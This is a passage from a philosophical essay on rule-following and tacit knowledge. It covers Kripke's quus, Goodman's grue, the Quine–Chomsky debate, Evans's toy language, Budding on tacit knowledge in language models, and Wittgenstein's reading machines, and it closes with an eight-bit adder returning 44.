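This gives some support to the view that teachers infer understanding. Before the test of ten ordinary sums, the teacher's probability for a correct answer on the sum where the rival departs from addition was about 0.901, and afterwards it is 0.9989. She has never set that sum, so performance does support a conclusion that goes beyond the sums tested. Croom overlooks this when he restates the argument with quus and its variants and says that one might "just as legitimately" credit the child Jones with any of the other rules. That would be true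 only if the rules had been equally probable to begin with, because two hypotheses can fit the evidence equally well and still differ in probability by a factor of 900.

McDowell can point out that the teacher, not the pupil's answers, supplied the factor of 900. She got it from her experience of other children, or simply from being the kind of creature who finds addition natural and quus bizarre. If someone challenged her to justify it, the pupil's ten answers would not help her.

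The example favours him in one respect, because it contains only one rival, which the test never checks. Suppose the teacher instead divides the same 0.001 among an endless list of rivals, each of which departs from addition at a different sum. She gives half of it to the first rival, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third, and so on. If she sets the first ten of those sums and the pupil gets them all right, only 1/1024 of the 0.001 is left, and the odds in favour of addition rise to 921,600 to 1. Had she given 99 per cent of it to rivals further down the list, the same ten answers could not have raised the odds above about 909 to 1. Testing can therefore reduce the probability left to the rivals, but how fast it does so depends on how she divided that probability beforehand, and some rivals always remain.

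Other kinds of evidence can also shift the odds. Hossein Khani, in *Blackburn's Wittgenstein*, defends Blackburn's view with the example of a man who moves bricks by the rule "add 2", which he takes to mean "add 2 up to 1000 and then add 4". If he cannot carry four bricks at a time, he may complain well before the thousandth brick that he will not be able to carry on. A pupil who follows the ordinary rule has no reason to make this complaint. Suppose that a follower of the odd rule would complain in nine cases out of ten. If the pupil says nothing, the odds against the odd rule go from 900 to 1 to 9,000 to 1, even though he hasn't written any numbers past 1000. McDowell would reply that step 1 covers every manifestation of understanding, including silence about bricks. There could be a man whose odd rule never shows in what he says about bricks either. That is correct, but the rival hypothesis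 soon becomes hard to take seriously if it requires the odd rule to stay hidden in so many kinds of behaviour.

None of these calculations refers to anything inside the pupil. The hypothesis that he is adding affects them only through the probabilities it assigns to his answers. If the teacher replaces "he is in a state that guides him to the sum" with "he will go on giving the sum", every figure in the table stays the same. This is probably the best way to understand the charge of idleness. The teacher needs hypotheses that cover sums she hasn't seen, because otherwise she could infer nothing about an eleventh answer from the first ten, but she needn't also suppose that an inner state produces the pattern unless she knows something about that state apart from the pattern.

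Another of Kripke's rivals to addition, which Hossein Khani calls "skaddition", separates the two kinds of hypothesis completely. Skaddition gives the sum whenever the numbers are small enough for the speaker to add in a lifetime, and 5 otherwise. A teacher could be certain of every answer she will ever hear from someone and still have no view about whether he follows addition or skaddition, so her certainty cannot rest on having settled that question.

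### Laws of nature go beyond their evidence too

According to the parity objection, inferring a state of understanding is no worse than the inferences made in ordinary science. Physicists have tested a finite number of pieces of copper, yet they conclude that all copper conducts electricity, including copper that nobody has mined and copper on planets that nobody will visit. If going beyond the evidence were enough to discredit the pictured state, it would also discredit every law of nature, which few people would accept.

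Blackburn uses a more ordinary example, a brittle glass, which tends to break when something strikes it. This tendency could show itself in endless places and times, with endless blows and surfaces. He asks whether it includes breaking against a rock on Alpha Centauri, and what we should say if scientists told us that the glass would decay before it arrived. We would surely still call it brittle. Blackburn directs the example at Kripke, who had argued that a person's dispositions are finite and so cannot settle what they mean by "plus" for enormous numbers. It works equally well against the view that finite evidence cannot support a claim about endless cases. As Hossein Khani explains, Blackburn separates the doubt whether dispositions could make it true that someone means addition from an inductive doubt about dispositions of any sort. The inductive doubt would apply to glasses too, so it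 is not specific to minds.

The parity objection succeeds against step 4 if that step is meant to count against the pictured state on its own. McDowell can hardly reject the objection, because he allows scientists to predict the pupil's numbers from a physiological mechanism. That mechanism would go beyond its evidence just as far as the pictured state does, yet he says that postulating it would not be idle. So his complaint about the pictured state must be that it is idle, and the parity objection does not answer that complaint until someone shows that the state is useful in the way a scientific hypothesis is.

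Published criticism has mostly ignored this step. Blackburn answered McDowell on ethics in *Reply: Rule-Following and Moral Realism* (1981). The passages that Hossein Khani quotes from it defend what Blackburn calls quasi-realism, a programme for showing that people who regard moral judgements as expressions of attitude may still call them true or false. Blackburn suggests that Wittgenstein could count as one of its protagonists. Those passages dispute the conclusion about morality that McDowell hoped to reach, but they do not address the inference from the page to the mechanism. Croom, who takes McDowell's side, complained in 2010 that other critics had neglected the mechanism, with Gerald Lang discussing it only in passing and Olle Blomberg not at all. Croom thinks this weakens their objections, because McDowell uses his doubts about the mechanism to cast doubt on the rails.

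### What a useful state would have to do

Brittleness also shows how postulating a state can add nothing to a prediction. Suppose someone has seen ten glasses of a certain make break and expects the eleventh to break. If he adds that these glasses are brittle, and means only that they tend to break, he has restated his expectation. But if he adds that their surfaces are full of tiny cracks that spread when a blow stresses the glass, he has a further reason for it. He can look for the cracks by putting an unstruck glass under a microscope. He also has some grounds for an opinion about whether such a glass would break near Alpha Centauri, because he has no reason to think cracks behave differently there.

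Anyone who defends the pictured state faces a dilemma. He can define it by its correct outputs, as whatever it is in the pupil that yields 1002 after 1000 and the right number everywhere else, but then it adds no support, for the reason given with the table of probabilities. Or he can describe it without mentioning the outputs, as a watchmaker describes gears, and then it may add support. If a neurologist found something in the pupil's brain that was a hundred times more likely in someone who will write 1002 than in someone who will write 1004, the odds of 1002 over 1004 would rise from 900:1 to 90,000:1. But the defender would then have to explain what the state has to do with the correctness of the numbers.

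McDowell raises this second difficulty himself, straight after his concession about physiology, and it is why he introduces the dissociated man, who writes the right numbers without any sense of going on in the same way. A physiological mechanism could be good evidence that he would write those numbers. But the teacher also expected him to write them because they struck him as the next step in what he was doing. McDowell calls the content of her expectation "not purely behavioural". He thinks that postulating a psychological mechanism also does nothing to support her confidence that pupils will not become dissociated in this way.

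McDowell's example proves less than he seems to want. A physiologist might one day predict the feeling as well as the numbers. People sometimes report that their own actions feel automatic or alien, and nothing in the example rules out a discoverable condition of the brain that causes such feelings. A mechanism that accounted for both the numbers and the sense of going on in the same way would support everything the teacher expects of her pupil.

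She still could not learn from it that the numbers are right. The pupil who writes 1004 also has the sense of going on in the same way, and some mechanism in him no doubt produces both his numbers and his feeling. The two cases show that either the feeling or the correct number can occur without the other. A description of what happens in a person, including how it feels to him, fits equally well whether he goes right or wrong.

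Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, a survey of the debate that Kripke started, turns this into a general condition. If "horse" means horse, there are endless truths about how a speaker ought to apply it, since it applies to horses anywhere, however remote, and never to cows. So we should be able to read off which uses are correct from any state proposed as the speaker's meaning horse by "horse". A disposition seems to fail this test, because being disposed to use a word in a certain way implies at most that one will use it that way, and people can be disposed to make mistakes. Boghossian says that he is stating this objection and has not yet assessed it, and that whether dispositions really fail is a much more complicated question.

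Croom considers several ways to meet the condition by building correctness into the state. The state might contain a list of all the right answers, but the list would be endless and would include sums that no one has ever thought about. It might instead contain a few examples and the words "and so on". These help only someone who already knows what counts as going on in the same way, which is what the state was supposed to explain. A further rule might specify how to interpret "and so on", but that rule would also need either an endless list or an "and so on" of its own.

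In his last attempt, Croom drops the idea that the state contains anything and treats it as a cause that disposes the person to act in accord with the rule. But we then infer the rule from what the person is disposed to do, so he can never break it. If he writes 1004, he was following a different rule. Blackburn doesn't think this follows, because people are also disposed to check their answers and take some of them back, so there is a sense in which an answer can be a mistake by the person's own standards. Croom treats the failure of these attempts as a refutation of the whole idea of a psychological mechanism for grasping rules. That seems hasty, because somebody might make a better attempt. The failures do show how hard it is to describe a state's workings in a way that also determines which numbers are right.

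McDowell's argument is strong against a state defined by its correct outputs, but much weaker against one described independently of them, because whether such a state would support the teacher's expectation is partly a scientific question.

### Green emeralds and grue ones

Blackburn calls the odd rule a "Goodman competitor", after a puzzle that the American philosopher Nelson Goodman published in the 1950s. Goodman invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before some future moment t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald anyone has examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. The evidence for "all emeralds are green" is equally evidence for "all emeralds are grue", yet the two hypotheses imply different colours for the first emerald that someone digs up after t.

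Grue has the same structure as quus, and the same calculation applies. If someone begins by thinking green 900 times more probable than grue, looking at emeralds before t will leave the ratio at 900 to 1. The natural objection is that green deserves its advantage because it is simpler, since the definition of "grue" mentions a time and "green" needs no such definition. Goodman replied by introducing "bleen", which applies to things examined before t and found blue, and to things not examined before t that are green. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise, so to him "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a time.

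Something similar is true of addition and quus if one has only the words to go on. But simplicity can also be measured by the number of states a machine needs. The adder with the hidden lock needs 102 states and an ordinary adder needs two, whatever anyone calls the functions they compute. So someone who knows what a machine is made of has a reason, independent of their vocabulary, to think one hypothesis simpler. Goodman's puzzle is hardest for someone who knows only a thing's past performance, which is also the position in which McDowell places the observer of the "+2" series.

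Goodman's own solution was to look at how the words had been used. People have repeatedly used "green" in successful predictions, and nobody has used "grue" that way, so "green" has become what he called entrenched. This resembles McDowell's view that the teacher's confidence depends on what human beings share. In both cases, the hypothesis is favoured partly because of facts about the people judging it.

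Grue differs from the odd rules in two important ways. First, nobody has to postulate a hidden state to predict the colour of the next emerald. People reason straight from the emeralds they have seen to the ones they have not, which is how McDowell says people reason about the pupil. Second, emeralds don't make mistakes. If the first emerald after t turned out to be blue, a prediction would have failed, but the pupil who writes 1004 has made a mistake, or at least his teacher thinks so. Hossein Khani considers a variant that allows for mistakes by asking about the word "green" instead of the stones. If everyone came to apply "green" to green things until t and to blue things afterwards, would that simply be what "green" means? He says Blackburn would reject this, just as Blackburn would reject the claim that kicking dogs for fun is right in a community that approves of it.

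The pupil also faces a version of Goodman's problem. His teacher has to judge him from a page of his numbers, and he first had to learn the rule from a handful of hers. McDowell raises this problem when he discusses concepts such as kindness, for which nobody can write down a formula. A learner gets a few instances and some talk about why they count, and then he manages new cases without help. McDowell objects that supposing the learner has worked out a universal formula and now applies it makes his success harder to explain. It was already remarkable that he goes on correctly after so little instruction, and now we must also explain how he found the right formula from the same few examples, when endless others would have fitted them.

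The formula would be a lucky guess, though, only if the learner started out neutral between "add 2" and its rivals, and there is no reason to think that children do. A child who starts with odds like his teacher's, about 900 to 1 in favour of "add 2", needs very few examples. McDowell would attribute this bias to common human nature and a shared form of life, and he is content to call it a remarkable fact. A psychologist would probably want to know what in the child explains it, and might hope to find out by experiment.

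## Tacit knowledge: the case for inferring a guiding state

An English speaker understands sentences that nobody has used before and builds new ones that conform to grammatical rules she could not write down. Many linguists conclude that she has the rules anyway. Philosophers use "tacit knowledge" for a state that explains why someone conforms to rules they cannot put into words. Those who defend the inference to such a state look at how speakers learn a language, lose it, and revise their understanding of a word, as well as at the correct sentences they produce.

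### Danish schoolboys and equivalent grammars

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, accepted only part of this. He imagined two schools in Denmark, one teaching boys English from an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin and the other from a streamlined modern one. The two grammars are extensionally equivalent, meaning they allow the same infinite set of sentences, and the boys all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit what every boy says, because both describe it truly, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Quine treats guiding as cause and effect, and adds the strict requirement that the person know the rule and be able to state it. By this standard, neither grammar guides native speakers of English, though both fit what they say.

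The linguist Noam Chomsky held that native speakers are guided by rules they have never stated, and that when two grammars yield the same sentences, it may be that only one of them actually guides the speakers. Quine accepted that speakers have some unconscious habit of building sentences out of parts, since nobody could learn infinitely many sentences one at a time. He objected to the further claim that they have one system of rules rather than another that would yield the same sentences.

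The disagreement is easier to see in a toy language whose sentences are "ha", "ha ha", "ha ha ha" and so on. In one grammar, "ha" is a sentence, and adding "ha" to the front of a sentence makes another. A second grammar adds the new "ha" to the end. Both allow the same strings, but the first builds "ha ha ha" as ha + (ha ha) and the second as (ha ha) + ha. Quine raised the same question about a sentence ABC, asking whether its real parts are AB and C or A and BC. He thought asking the speakers would be no use, because the investigator doesn't yet understand the question himself.

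Unlike addition and quus, the two grammars agree on every possible case, so no further sentence would separate them. Choosing the simpler one doesn't help either. Quine argues that if every alternative is hopelessly complicated, the linguist can pick the simplest grammar as he always did, without claiming that speakers prefer it. That claim adds something only when the alternatives are about equally manageable, and then simplicity won't decide between them.

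Quine allowed that speakers might really have one grammar and not the other, but only if the difference shows in how they are disposed to behave, beyond which strings they accept. He suggested looking at the transformations and inferences they make. For example, an English speaker asked to shorten "The boy ate the fish and the girl ate the fish" may say "The boy ate the fish and so did the girl", which treats "ate the fish" as a unit. Nothing in English stands in for "the boy ate" in the same way. This is the sort of evidence Quine wanted, but it bears on his question only if speakers shorten sentences using the same units they use to build them.

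### Chomsky's answers to Quine and Kripke

Chomsky's *Knowledge of Language* (1986) treats a grammar as a hypothesis about a real state of the speaker's mind. As with any other hypothesis, evidence of any kind may bear on it, so evidence from another language can help decide between two grammars that generate the same English sentences. Children in Osaka and London start with the same equipment for learning to speak. Suppose that a child could arrive at one of the two English grammars only by starting with an assumption that would make Japanese impossible to learn. That would be a reason to think that English speakers don't have that grammar, even though it fits every sentence they utter.

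In *Quine and Chomsky*, King reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered Quine adequately, but argues that Chomsky did not. The argument from Japanese seems to meet the charge that nothing could ever favour one of two equivalent grammars. But it makes the choice depend on a theory of what children bring to learning a language, and that theory needs its own evidence. The argument also does not guarantee that linguists will be able to decide between any particular pair of grammars.

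Chomsky also rejected the idea that a language is a set of dispositions to speak, because he was hardly more likely to utter a given English sentence than a given Japanese one. Quine replied that a disposition is a tendency to respond in specific circumstances. Solubility, for example, is the tendency to dissolve in water, not the probability of dissolving regardless of circumstances. A speaker's dispositions likewise include how they respond when asked whether a sentence sounds right.

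Kripke suggested that people credit one another with following a rule when their answers agree with those of the community. Chomsky objected that we still describe small children as following a rule for the past tense when they say "sleeped" for "slept", although adults don't say this. The mistake is better evidence of a rule than a correct "walked" would be, because the child could have copied "walked" from her parents.

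Chomsky also rejected the demand, which Kusch reads Kripke as making, that a speaker should be able to justify her answer by pointing to the state she is in. On his view, her initial equipment and the speech she has heard have put her in a state that includes the rule, and she applies it without having grounds for doing so.

Ginsborg distinguishes two senses of grasping a rule in a note to *Wittgenstein on Going On*. For Chomsky, a person grasps a rule of grammar if her mind or brain has a structure that enables her to produce and understand a certain range of sentences. Ginsborg, like most philosophers who write about the pupil in Wittgenstein's example, has a more demanding sense in mind, which a neural mechanism alone does not satisfy. Chomsky could therefore be right about the structure without having identified what these philosophers mean by grasping a rule.

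### A language of a hundred sentences

In *Semantic theory and tacit knowledge* (1981), the British philosopher Gareth Evans described a case simple enough to show what the extra evidence would be. He considered a language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Every sentence consists of one name and one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. The name a stands for John and the predicate F means "is bald", so aF means that John is bald.

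Someone could state the meanings of all these sentences with 100 axioms, one for each. The axiom for aF would be that it is true if and only if John is bald. Or he could use twenty axioms for the words and one rule of combination:

- a stands for John (and so on for the other nine names);
- a thing satisfies F if and only if it is bald (and so on for the other nine predicates);
- a sentence is true if and only if the thing its name stands for satisfies its predicate.

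The meaning of aF follows from these three lines, and the meanings of the other 99 sentences follow in the same way. A fluent speaker gives the same responses whichever theory describes her.

Evans proposed reading the two theories as claims about what causes the speaker's responses. According to the list theory, she has 100 separate states, each of which explains her response to one sentence. According to the word theory, she has 20. Each response involves two of them, one for the name and one for the predicate, and each state contributes to her responses to 10 sentences. These claims have different consequences for how she learns the language and how she might lose it.

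Suppose a beginner already knows that the name comes first, and we teach her only ten sentences, aF, bG, cH and so on, so that she meets every word once. If she has a state for each word, she should now understand the ninety sentences she hasn't heard, but if she learns each sentence separately, she should understand none of them.

Loss works in a similar way. A speaker with word states who loses her state for a, through illness or forgetting, will stop understanding all ten sentences containing a at once. If she also loses her state for F, she will lose nineteen sentences in total, since aF contains both words. In a speaker with 100 separate states, nothing links these sentences. If she lost ten sentences at random, the chance that all ten would share a word is about one in 866 billion, because only twenty of the roughly 17 trillion possible sets of ten do.

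A brain injury need not destroy entries at random. If the brain stored the 100 entries in order of name, damage to one small area could remove all ten sentences containing a. But the same order would scatter the ten sentences containing F. If some patients lost every sentence with a certain name and others lost every sentence with a certain predicate, the pattern would be much harder to explain by the order of storage.

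The philosopher Martin Davies added a third kind of evidence, from revision. Suppose someone corrects the speaker about aF, and she learns that a is really the name of John's brother Jim. If she then changes her understanding of the other nine sentences containing a without further correction, her responses to all ten probably had a common cause.

Changes in how people use words can distinguish even more similar theories. Someone could drop the rule of combination and write it into each predicate axiom instead, as in "a sentence consisting of any name and F is true if and only if the thing the name stands for is bald." The new theory has twenty axioms instead of twenty-one, but it makes the same predictions about learning or losing a word. The predictions would differ if people started using these sentences about the past, so that aF meant that John was bald. A speaker with a single state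 for combining words could adjust all 100 sentences after a few examples. A speaker with ten separate predicate states, each including its own instructions for combining, would have to adjust the sentences one predicate at a time.

The pupil's ten correct answers did not shift the odds between addition and its rival. Here the evidence can shift the odds greatly, because the competing hypotheses assign very different probabilities to what happens during learning, loss and revision. This evidence is still behavioural, but it includes more than correct performance by a competent, unimpaired speaker.

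The same reasoning applies to sums. A child who forgets to carry will write 32 for 27 + 15 and 74 for 48 + 36, but will still get 23 + 14 right. One fault explains both mistakes and the correct answer, which suggests that the child was using a procedure with carrying as one of its steps. A child who had memorised the sums separately could make the same mistakes only by coincidence.

### Common causes, and whether to call them knowledge

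Davies generalised the example. On his account, a process is "causally systematic" relative to a pattern in its inputs and outputs if some component of the system helps to produce all the outputs that fit the pattern. In the example, the pattern covers the ten sentences containing a and the speaker's responses to them. This gives Chomsky's midpoint a fairly exact meaning. The component need not contain a written rule, and two systems with identical outputs can differ in whether they have such a component.

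Evans thought that a satisfactory account of the speaker's brain would settle which structure she had. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, thinks this gets the order wrong, since scientists would use the evidence of learning and loss to decide which account of the brain to accept. His more serious complaint is about the word "axioms". He asks why we shouldn't keep the list of 100 and add only a causal claim, for example that a single brain state plays a part in the speaker's response to every sentence containing *a*. That would accommodate the evidence without crediting her with even tacit knowledge that *a* stands for John.

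The causal claim supports a weaker prediction than the word axiom. It gives us reason to expect that a correction about aF will affect the other nine sentences, but not that they will all come to be about Jim. Now suppose the speaker learns an eleventh predicate, meaning "is tall", from one sentence about Harry. The list has no entries for the other nine new sentences, and anyone who wants to extend it must work them out from what the new word contributes. So describing the state in terms of what the word means is useful for prediction. Wright could still say that this description is useful to the theorist, and that the speaker needn't know anything of the kind.

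He also points out that Evans's theory has twenty-one axioms but only twenty states. A speaker with the right dispositions for names and predicates already combines them properly, so there is nothing left for the combination axiom to describe. Davies's evidence from revision partly answers this, because it shows how combining words could have a cause of its own. Wright further objects that Evans defines understanding a in terms of understanding F, and vice versa. That may be no worse than having two equations with two unknowns, and Wright grants that our ordinary idea of understanding a word has the same feature, but he wants something better in the description of a disposition.

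Wright's own proposal starts from homing pigeons. To explain how a pigeon finds its way back from an unfamiliar place, one could write a program that computes a flight direction from what the bird can sense, and then investigate whether the bird embodies that program. Nobody would infer that the pigeon knows what the program contains. Wright suggests treating a theory of meaning in the same way, without requiring a separate state for each axiom. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Miller argues that this alternative presupposes Evans and Davies's account instead of undercutting it. That seems right, because claiming that a brain embodies one program rather than an equivalent one requires evidence about causes, and the kind Evans and Davies use is the obvious choice. Wright admits that the notion of embodying information badly needs clarification.

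Evans did not think tacit knowledge was a kind of belief, despite its name, and Wright suspects that Evans's argument is decisive. A rat that has been sick after eating a certain food will avoid it in future. Saying that the rat believes the food is poisonous adds nothing to saying that the food made it sick and that it now avoids it. A person who believes the food is poisonous can use that belief in many other ways. She can keep the food away from her family, feed it to them, or eat a little more of it every day to build up resistance, depending on her other beliefs and what she wants.

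In this respect a speaker's state for a word is like the rat's. It only helps her form beliefs about what sentences mean. Wright asks what desire makes her use the supposed belief this way, and what else she might do with it if she wanted something different, and he finds no answer. He thinks it doesn't help much to call the state an intention instead, because an intention can lead to failed attempts and to a search for other means, and nothing in the speaker's state seems to correspond to these. John Campbell had objected that some real knowledge also serves few purposes, such as knowing the plot of *Bleak House*. Wright replies that even this knowledge affects behaviour differently depending on a person's other beliefs and desires. For example, someone who knows the plot can lie about it.

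Not everyone accepts the argument. Weiss (2004), in *Knowledge of Meaning*, argues that speakers have genuine knowledge of what words mean, even if they can't state it, and Waights Hickman holds that such knowledge is accessible to reason. This is quite plausible for the words of Evans's toy language, since a speaker who is asked why she took aF to be about John can answer that a is his name. It is much less plausible for the rules by which English speakers combine words into sentences, which are the rules Quine and Chomsky disagreed about.

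### Whether the state guides or only causes

McDowell's dilemma was that a state defined by its correct outputs adds nothing to a prediction, while a state described independently of them may have nothing to do with correctness. Evans and Davies avoid the first difficulty. A speaker could respond correctly to all 100 sentences without having the states they describe, so those states are more than whatever produces the right responses. The hypothesis that she has them lets us predict the effects of future injuries and corrections, much as the gear hypothesis let us make predictions about a watch.

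They are much weaker against the second. Evans describes the state for the name *a* by its role in leading the speaker to judge that *aF* is true if and only if John is bald. That judgement already has a meaning, so his account starts with a speaker who understands whole sentences and explains how that understanding depends on her understanding of the words. It doesn't try to explain what makes her right to take *a* as referring to John. A speaker who had misunderstood *a* from the start, and took all ten sentences containing it to be about Jim, would have an equally good common cause for her responses and would learn, forget and revise in the same patterns.

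Whether such a state guides the speaker depends on what guidance requires. It doesn't guide her by Quine's standard, because she can't state the rule, but it does by Chomsky's, because the rule is part of the structure that produces her sentences. Defining guidance in terms of grasping the rule doesn't settle the question, since the two sides disagree about what grasping is. If grasping a rule means being able to give it as one's reason, the state Evans and Davies describe causes the speaker's behaviour without guiding her.

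The pupil who has learned "add 2" is in a different position from the speaker of a language. He can state the rule, refuse to follow it, write a wrong number to annoy the teacher, or use the rule to count socks in pairs. His understanding serves many purposes, as a belief about poison does, so Evans's argument gives no reason to deny him real knowledge. But this difference also limits how much the case for tacit knowledge supports the teacher's inference, because Evans and Davies show how to find a hidden state most clearly in cases where it is least like the understanding she attributes to her pupil. She would learn more about that understanding by seeing what he can do with "add 2" outside the exercise.

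### Budding on language models

Davies had developed his account partly with artificial neural networks in mind, and concluded that they could not have tacit knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that large language models, the networks behind programs such as ChatGPT, can have it. She begins with the usual problem of underdetermination. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly may conform both to a rule about pointy and floppy ears and to a rule about the shape of the pupils. Testing it on a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils could show which rule better describes what the network does, but not what inside the network is responsible.

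Davies sets three conditions for tacit knowledge. First, the system's inputs and outputs must have meanings. Second, responses that form a pattern of meaning must have a common cause. In Budding's example, one component helps to produce the answer "Paris" to every question about where the Eiffel Tower is, and another helps to produce "Berlin" for the Brandenburg Gate. A network that had memorised each question separately would have no such component. Third, inputs with related meanings must share some property that leads the system to process them in the same way. Davies calls this syntactic structure, by which he means physical properties rather than grammar.

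He thought neural networks failed the condition of syntactic structure. They represent a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern in "a cup of coffee". Budding relaxes the condition. A language model represents words as long lists of numbers, which one can treat as positions in a space, and she thinks it is enough if inputs with similar meanings have nearby positions. In GPT-type models, "coffee" enters the network with the same numbers wherever it occurs, and the layers above then mix in the context, so the problem arises only in those layers. Closeness there is a matter of degree, and Budding doesn't specify how close two inputs must be.

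Budding's evidence for a common cause comes from a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They scrambled a model's internal activity until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought the answer back. This pointed to certain components in the middle layers. They then altered the numerical weights in one of these components so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model also gave the new answer to differently worded questions, while its answers about other things mostly stayed the same. Budding thinks this is roughly what one would expect from changing a common cause. If the model had memorised the answer to each question separately, changing one answer would not have changed the others.

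She finds the evidence compelling but preliminary. The alterations did not always carry over to reworded questions, and they sometimes affected unrelated answers. The experiment she analyses used GPT-J, an early model. She considers it reasonable to assume that newer models are similar, though nobody has shown this. She also leaves aside whether a state that meets Davies's conditions counts as knowledge.

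The most worrying result came from Peter Hase and colleagues, who found in 2023 that altering other parts of the network worked about as well as altering the parts that the restoration method had picked out. Budding concludes that the method may not reliably locate the common causes, which could be spread over several layers. But the result also weakens the inference from the alterations themselves. If a change in one place can redirect many answers even when the original fact was not stored there, then the spread of the new answer does not show that the old answers depended on that place. Budding uses the same spread to support her relaxed version of syntactic structure, so that condition has little independent evidence.

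The location of the Eiffel Tower is also a single fact, though people can ask about it in many ways. "Add 2" is a rule with a new answer for every number, so networks that do arithmetic, which researchers have also examined from the inside, are a closer parallel to the pupil. Even for single facts, Davies's conditions don't require the system to be right. If the model had tacit knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, a completely successful alteration would leave it with the same kind of state, affecting its answers in the same way, but placing the tower in Rome.

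## Whether finding the mechanism would settle which rule is followed

Suppose neuroscientists have a complete diagram of the part of the brain that Wittgenstein's pupil uses for numbers. They can trace how the order "add 2" leads to each figure he writes, and they have checked the diagram by changing connections and watching his answers change. They could then probably predict what he will write after 1000.

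They may not be able to say from the diagram what he should write there to keep following the same rule. If the diagram leads them to expect 1004, they still have to decide whether he is about to make a mistake in adding 2 or is correctly following some other rule.

### Reading and the mechanisms behind it

Wittgenstein says in §149 that there should be two ways to identify a state of an apparatus, by its construction and by what it does. In §§156–158 he turns to reading, where people feel sure there is an apparatus although they know nothing about its construction.

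Wittgenstein uses "reading" to mean only turning print into speech, dictation into writing and so on, with or without understanding. A practised reader says a printed word aloud, and a beginner who has memorised the passage says the same word while pretending to read it. Wittgenstein thinks the same thing may take place in both their minds as they say it. People then want to say that the difference must lie in two different mechanisms in the unconscious mind or the brain. He replies that these mechanisms are "only hypotheses, models designed to explain, to sum up, what you observe".

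Wittgenstein then imagines people trained to serve as reading machines. Early on, a pupil happens to get a word right. A bystander says that he is reading, but the teacher says it was an accident. The pupil keeps getting words right, and after a while the teacher says that now he can read. Wittgenstein thinks it makes no sense to ask which word the pupil really read first, unless somebody stipulates an answer, such as the first word in the first run of fifty correct ones. The question would make sense for a pianola, a mechanical piano that plays from holes in a paper roll, because one could say that it began to read when somebody connected certain parts. In the pupil's case, what changed was his behaviour, and the teacher was talking about that all along.

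An objector says that if we knew more about the brain, we could look inside and see that the reading connection had just formed. Wittgenstein asks how the objector knows there is such a connection. If he thinks it is probable, he should say how probable, and on what evidence. If he thinks there must be one, he is expressing a way of explaining things that he finds very convincing, not reporting a discovery about brains.

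This challenge is somewhat weaker now that brain scans show changes as people learn to read. But to find those changes, scientists first had to sort people into readers and non-readers by asking them to read. If they had found someone who read fluently without the usual changes, they would have revised their account of the brain rather than concluded that he couldn't read.

Morelli (2018), in *Wittgenstein on dispositions as abilities*, traces the same comparison to the *Blue and Brown Books*, which Wittgenstein dictated in the 1930s. Wittgenstein treats the pianola there as a clear case of guidance by a mechanism, since the pattern of holes guides the hammers. He accepts the pianola as a simile for a person who acts on written signs, but says that no such mechanism is actually involved in the exercises he has described. This is more plausible as a claim about the description, which is complete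 without mentioning a mechanism, than as a claim about what is in the person's head, where it would be rash.

### The machine on paper and the machine in the room

In §193 Wittgenstein considers the feeling that a machine's future movements are already in it, like objects in a drawer that we only have to take out. Anyone who feels this has forgotten that the parts can bend, break off or melt. People remember this when they want to know what a particular machine will do, but forget it when they use the machine, or a drawing of it, as a symbol for a way of moving. For example, the piston in an engineer's drawing of a crank and piston can't jam, and we derive its next position much as we derive 625 from being told to find the twenty-fifth number in the series 1, 4, 9, 16.

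The confusion starts when someone thinks the metal machine's movement is as certain as the movement in the drawing. The metal could obviously move in other ways, so it then seems that the right movement must be present in it in some stronger, more mysterious way. In §194 Wittgenstein compares this supposed presence to a shadow of the movement itself. Morelli finds a similar warning in notes that Friedrich Waismann made from Wittgenstein's ideas. There, the word "disposition" must not stand for a "shadowy something" that already contains every future use of a sign.

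The two-state adder described earlier, which gives the right digit even in columns that nobody will ever reach, is a table on paper, so it cannot break down. A box of relays matches that table only while the relays work. Moore's proofs are about machines that always follow their tables, so they can show that a box adds numbers of any length only if we assume that it will always follow its table.

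When a relay sticks, we say the box has gone wrong because we are comparing it with the adder's table. We could also write a longer table that includes the stuck relay, and the box would match it perfectly before and after the relay stuck. Both tables are accurate about what the box has done so far, and the longer one is more accurate about what it will do next. Our reason for calling the sticking a fault must therefore come from something other than the box's movements.

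### An adder that returns 44

An eight-bit adder takes two eight-digit binary numbers and returns a third of the same length. Each column has its own circuit, which receives one digit from each number and the carry from the column to its right. The circuit outputs 1 if an odd number of these three inputs are 1s, and passes on a carry if at least two are.

In binary, 200 is 11001000 and 100 is 01100100. The adder produces no carry until the seventh column from the right, which contains two 1s. That column writes 0 and carries 1. The eighth column then has a 1 and a carry, so it also writes 0 and carries 1. The full result is 100101100, or 300, but the adder has room for only eight of the nine digits, so it loses the last carry and outputs 00101100, or 44.

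An engineer might say that the device adds but has overflowed, meaning that the sum was too big for it. It could equally be adding modulo 256, which works like the hours on a clock but starts again at 256. In that case 44 is the right answer. Of the 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, the device gets 32,640 wrong if it is meant to add and none wrong if it is meant to add modulo 256.

Nobody could choose between these descriptions by studying the circuit diagram, because it is the same for both. Suppose one of these adders is used in a shop till that works in pence. A customer buys two things, for £2 and £1, and the till charges her 44p instead of £3, which is a fault. Suppose an identical adder controls a turntable that divides the circle into 256 steps. If the table is at step 200 and has to move on by 100, it passes zero and stops at step 44, which is the correct position.

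Computers often use the leftmost digit to mark negative numbers, and on the usual convention 11001000 stands for −56. The adder is then computing −56 + 100, and 44 is the ordinary sum, with no overflow. Someone could also read the voltages the other way round, so that a high voltage means 0 and a low one means 1. The inputs are then 55 and 155, the output is 211, and the device always returns one more than the sum (modulo 256). So the diagram does not determine even which numbers go in until somebody decides what the voltages stand for.

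Examining more of the machine would help, though perhaps less than expected. If a wire takes the last carry to a warning lamp, the designer probably regarded 44 as an error. In the turntable, the same wire might go to a counter of complete turns. An investigator who wanted to be sure would read the manual or check whether anyone complained when the display showed 44.

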